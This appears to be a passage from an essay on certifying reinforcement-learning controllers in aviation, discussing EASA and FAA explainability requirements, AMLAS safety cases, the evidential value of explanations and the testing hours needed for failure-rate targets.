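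Collins Aerospace has taken a small neural network through the FAA's process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because it is a level D function and the pilot makes the decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins described the network and its intended operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a project-specific document that records how the applicant will show compliance. The items Bezzecchi and colleagues list do not include an explanation of why the network recommends one altitude over another.

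According to the FAA's roadmap, developers used machine learning to produce the risk models for ACAS X. However, the system's policy did not come from trial and error, so its acceptance is weak support for accepting a policy that did.

The authorities also disagree about what to examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins, report that the FAA thinks ED-324 emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to changes in the input and behaviour outside the intended conditions, and then show that the installed system meets them. An explanation of the finished policy would suit this approach better than a record of its training.

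### What explainability has to deliver

EASA's definition of explainability requires that people receive understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a program produces its results, with the right amount of detail at the right time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe two versions of the requirement.

Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, who have to interpret an output and decide what to do about it. Development explainability is for engineers and certifiers, who have to trace and justify the model's behaviour. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, adds accident investigators to the second group and notes that full details of a deep network would be useless to a pilot mid-flight.

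Some EASA material covers more than how a program produces its results. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wants users, organisations and authorities to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A task explanation would cover the intended function, and an environment explanation would cover many of the limitations and assumptions. An applicant who supplied only feature attributions would leave these out.

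EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. If a drone's display shows "Strong headwind likely ahead" three seconds after the operator's last chance to intervene, the message is accurate but does not make that flight safer.

The FAA is more doubtful about explanations of learned systems. Its roadmap notes that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of a design, and that such explanations do not extend readily to AI. Engineers can trace each line of ordinary software back to a requirement, but they cannot do the same for a network's thousands of weights. The roadmap also claims that only the inputs and outputs can explain the internal dynamics of a system developed from data. This is too strong for small networks, since engineers can calculate how far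 a network of ten neurons departs from a linear control law, but it is closer to the truth for large ones.

The FAA also wants people to stop describing AI as if it were human. It believes pilots need to understand that they are using a system, not dealing with somebody they can reason or negotiate with. EASA, by contrast, has a category called human-AI teaming. A conversational explanation might suit that category, but it could encourage the misunderstanding the FAA fears. The same concern applies to examining software as if it were a trainee, as in Machine Basic Training.

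### Where the simulator and the reward fit in

EASA wrote Issue 02 for systems that learn from data. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, developers must show that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the intended operation. They must test the model on independent data, put numerical limits on its errors in new conditions, and identify the training hardware and software. If they claim that the training process makes the model safe, they must also qualify those tools, which means proving that they are reliable enough for the purpose.

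These requirements are awkward for reinforcement learning, because the simulator is both a training tool and the source of the data. The data also depend on the policy. A drone that learns early to avoid rivers will collect few observations over water, however accurately the simulator represents water. Engineers would therefore need to check the simulator before training and also keep a record of the states the drone visited.

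The reward takes the place of the labels. A badly chosen penalty affects every decision that involves it, not just one example as a wrong label does. The reward also doesn't specify the correct action in a given state, so there may be no list of right answers for measuring the finished controller's precision, one of the properties on the FAA's list.

According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 requires developers to justify their training "scenarios" as well as their data, and scenarios would naturally include a simulator. The questions EASA suggests authorities ask applicants include what task the system supports, what it should not be used for and whether the tests cover abnormal conditions. None of the suggested questions refers to a reward, but an applicant could answer the first two much better by showing what the reward makes worthwhile, with worked examples of its trade-offs, than by giving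 its formula.

### Setting the evidence by criticality and autonomy

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, proposed guidelines to fill part of this gap. They sort applications into levels A to D by criticality (how serious a failure would be) and autonomy (how much the system does without a person). The level determines what evidence an applicant must supply. They consider the lack of such guidelines the main obstacle for these systems. That may be true of planning tools, but guidelines would not have helped the learned air traffic control agent that let two aircraft come too close in one of its 100 test runs.

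Criticality and autonomy affect explanations in different ways. Criticality determines how strong the evidence must be, while autonomy determines who needs the explanation. Four invented cases show the difference:

| | A person decides | The system acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is a nuisance | It suggests a cruising altitude. The pilot needs a short reason. | It reassigns parking stands. Staff need a record to consult after complaints. |
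| Failure could kill | It recommends a turn to keep aircraft apart. The controller must be able to recognise bad advice, and the developer must show that bad advice is rare. | A drone avoids other aircraft. The certifier needs evidence about the environment and the policy before the flight. |

In the bottom left case, the controller is part of the safety argument, so the applicant has to show that real controllers reject bad recommendations in time. A policy explanation would therefore need to be tested with people. In the bottom right case, a message to the operator may arrive too late to matter. Evidence that people understand the drone also cannot replace evidence that it responds to the right things.

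### A safety argument for a delivery vehicle

Engineers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources for ED-324. AMLAS was meant for supervised learning. *AMLAS-RL* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a delivery vehicle that must reach its destination without a collision. The table shows where explanations could form part of the safety argument for a small vehicle that drives on pavements.

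| AMLAS stage | Question about the vehicle | Explanation that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Where does it drive, how fast and among whom? | Environment |
| Safety requirements | How far from a pedestrian must it start to brake? | Environment and task |
| Data management | Does the simulator include wet pavements and small children? | Environment |
| Model learning | Does the reward make it worth waiting for a pedestrian? | Task |
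| Verification | Does it brake for every pedestrian, in any light? | Policy |
| Deployment | Do the real sensors and brakes behave like the simulated ones? | Environment |

Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 1 metre before it starts to brake and 2 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 1 metre, it must react when a pedestrian is 4 metres away. On a wet pavement the brakes are half as effective, so the braking distance doubles and the vehicle must react at 6 metres. If the simulator contains only dry pavements, the engineers may write "4 metres" into the requirements and prove that the controller meets them. An environment explanation that lists the surfaces in the simulator would let a certifier catch this mistake.

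Suppose the reward is −1 for every second of travel and −100 for a collision. The vehicle can wait ten seconds for a pedestrian to pass, or drive on with a 5 per cent risk of hitting them. Waiting loses 10 points and driving on loses 5 on average, so the best policy is to drive on. For the vehicle to wait even when the risk is only one in 10,000, the collision penalty would have to exceed 100,000. A task explanation that showed this threshold would be much more useful to a certifier than one that said only that the reward "penalises collisions".

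A policy explanation could help with a different part of the argument by extending test results to untested conditions. The engineers might have run 1,000 tests in sunshine and want to claim that the vehicle also brakes in cloudy weather. If they can show that braking depends only on the distance measured by a laser, the light should make no difference and the tests support the wider claim. If the network reacts to pedestrians' shadows, the tests are not evidence of how it brakes on a cloudy day. The wider claim therefore depends on the explanation being correct.

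*RL-STPA* (2026) gives an example of such an argument based on a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. It judged a learned agent safe to deploy only in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The agent had also not kept strictly to the minimum distance from obstacles, so a penalty for this was added to the reward function. The limits on wind and obstacles concern the environment, and the new penalty changes the task. Neither step required an explanation of the network's internal workings.

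### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation can help a team understand its own system without being evidence for a certifier. To support a claim in a safety case, it should pass four tests.

*Fidelity* requires the explanation to describe the controller in the product, not only a readable model that imitates it. Retraining can change the reasons for a policy's actions without changing its test scores, so engineers would have to produce a new explanation for every new set of weights. The FAA already expects each new version of a learned system to go through safety assurance.

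The explanation must cover all the conditions in the claim, including the rare and dangerous ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the usual software measure of coverage fails for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program, but every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. The measure is still informative for a decision tree, because each test follows one path and a tree with 385 leaves therefore needs at least 385 tests. For a network, engineers have to define coverage by the conditions the system operates in, such as distances, speeds, surfaces, weather and combinations of these.

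An explanation should be independently checkable, because one that relies on the controller's own estimates can repeat the controller's mistakes. Someone could check it with a different model, with measurements from real vehicles, or by changing one thing and observing the result. The program that produces the explanation also needs scrutiny. EASA's paper proposes that an organisation should qualify any AI-based tool whose output it relies on for safety without full and independent verification. By this reasoning, a network trained to estimate Shapley values would need qualification if a safety case depended on its charts.

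An explanation must be sensitive to faults, meaning that an unsafe policy would be likely to produce a different one. This is the easiest test to forget, because an explanation can be accurate and still fail it. Suppose a saliency map for the delivery vehicle highlights the area around a pedestrian's feet. It would do so if the network had learned to recognise legs, and it might do so if the network had learned to recognise the shadow beside them. The map is faithful in both cases, but it cannot distinguish the safe vehicle from the unsafe one. Removing the shadow from the image and checking whether the network still recognises the pedestrian would distinguish them.

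### How much a reassuring account is worth

The last of these tests has a simple mathematical form. Let $E$ be a reassuring explanation. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the policy is safe after a certifier has seen it:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid E)}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{safe})}{P(E \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose 95 per cent of safe policies and 80 per cent of unsafe ones would yield the same reassuring account. The odds of safety then rise by a factor of $0.95/0.80$, or about 1.19. If the certifier already thought the policy 90 per cent likely to be safe, the odds go from 9 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1, and the probability rises to 91.4 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many unsafe policies would pass:

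| Unsafe policies with the same account | Factor for the odds of safety | Probability of safety, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 91.4% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 94.5% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 97.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 99.4% |

Ten reassuring explanations provide less evidence if they share a blind spot, as ten saliency maps of the same network probably do. The last nine then add almost nothing, whereas ten independent explanations, each with a factor of 1.19, would have a combined factor of about 5.6.

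The same weak method gives much stronger evidence when its explanation looks wrong. With the original figures, this would happen for 5 per cent of safe policies and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. An explanation that looks wrong therefore cuts the odds of safety by a factor of four, and the probability falls from 90 to about 69 per cent. This fits developers' experience. Reward bars exposed the dominant shaping rewards in Lunar Lander, and a readable tree exposed an agent that had learned nothing about its goal. The developers would have learned much less if these explanations had looked right.

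The percentages here are assumptions, but engineers could measure them. They could train a set of controllers with deliberate faults, mix them with sound ones, and ask assessors to judge the explanations without knowing which controllers are faulty. If the assessors caught all of 20 faulty controllers, the engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the method misses fewer than 14 per cent of such faults. To get that figure below 5 per cent, the assessors would have to catch all of 59 faulty controllers.

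The study of the ASQ-IT search tool did something similar on a small scale, but the students who took part knew there was a fault to find, which certifiers would not know. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because engineers can plant only faults they have thought of.

### How much testing would be needed

If explanations are such weak evidence, an obvious alternative is to test the controller until nobody can reasonably doubt it. This works for some failure rates and not for others. To be 95 per cent confident that random failures occur at a rate below $r$ per hour, engineers need the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours, $e^{-rt}$, to be at most 5 per cent:

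$$e^{-rt} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The table applies this to the customary limits for a large airliner. The last column assumes 100 aircraft that fly day and night.

| Result of a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
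| Catastrophic | One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

One failure along the way would raise the catastrophic figure to about 4.7 billion hours.

Simulation is faster, but a thousand computers, each running 50 times faster than real time, would still need almost seven years to simulate three billion hours. A larger computing centre could do it in months. But the result would be a failure rate in the simulator, so at this level the evidence for the environment model matters more than the number of runs. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that occurs once in a million real hours, three billion simulated hours will not reveal it.

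The restriction to levels C and D looks sensible because engineers can collect most of the evidence they need about major failures by testing. They can't do this for catastrophic failures, so they need some other reason to believe that the untested situations are safe.

One such reason is a second system that limits the damage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, examined run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a learned component and a safer backup can take over. If the monitor misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000, the controller may give one dangerous command in a million hours instead of one in a billion. To support both figures, engineers would need about three million failure-free hours from the controller and about 3,000 dangerous commands, all caught by the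 monitor. Since either estimate could be wrong, the combined confidence is about 90 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the controller's mistakes. If both rely on the same camera, fog could cause both to fail at once. An explanation of which inputs drive the controller could help engineers choose different ones for the monitor.

### The dispute over explanation as assurance

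Researchers at York have argued for including explanations in safety cases. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli (2022) built part of a safety argument for a program that advises doctors when to take patients off a ventilator. They concluded that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient by themselves, and the calculations above support this. If an explanation shows that a program relies on an implausible measurement, a doctor can recognise the problem and an engineer can fix it before anyone is harmed. That is a reason to require explanations during development, even if an explanation that reveals no problem is only weak evidence of safety at the end.

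Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining opaque models when a readable one could do the job. An explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and make the original unnecessary. A readable controller avoids this problem and restores much of what engineers lose with a neural network, such as meaningful test coverage and a link from requirements to individual rules. However, a good readable controller may not exist for a given task, since decision trees have matched networks on some tasks and fallen well short on others. For a flight controller, it would be reasonable to try a readable version first and require the applicant to justify anything else with results.

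Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, prefer thorough testing to explanations. They doubt that current explanation methods can show a doctor whether to trust a particular decision, and they warn against requiring explanations for approval. Doctors have long relied on trials to prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. But clinical trials are typically designed to detect effects that occur in one patient in ten or one in a hundred. The argument therefore applies well to an altitude adviser at level D, but not to a controller that must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours, because no trial could be large enough to verify that rate.

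Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association also rejects the idea that calling something "AI" justifies less control or understanding.

The pilots' objection is partly about responsibility. A pilot who is answerable for a flight has a claim to know what the aircraft is doing and why, even if knowing this does not lower the accident rate. Statistics about other flights do not satisfy that claim. Taken literally, however, this standard would exclude almost any large neural network, because nobody can fully follow its processing. A more workable version would require that crews can predict what the system will do, recognise when it is outside its limits and take over in time. An applicant could test all three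 with pilots in a simulator, and a system that failed would be hard to defend even if its explanations seemed good.
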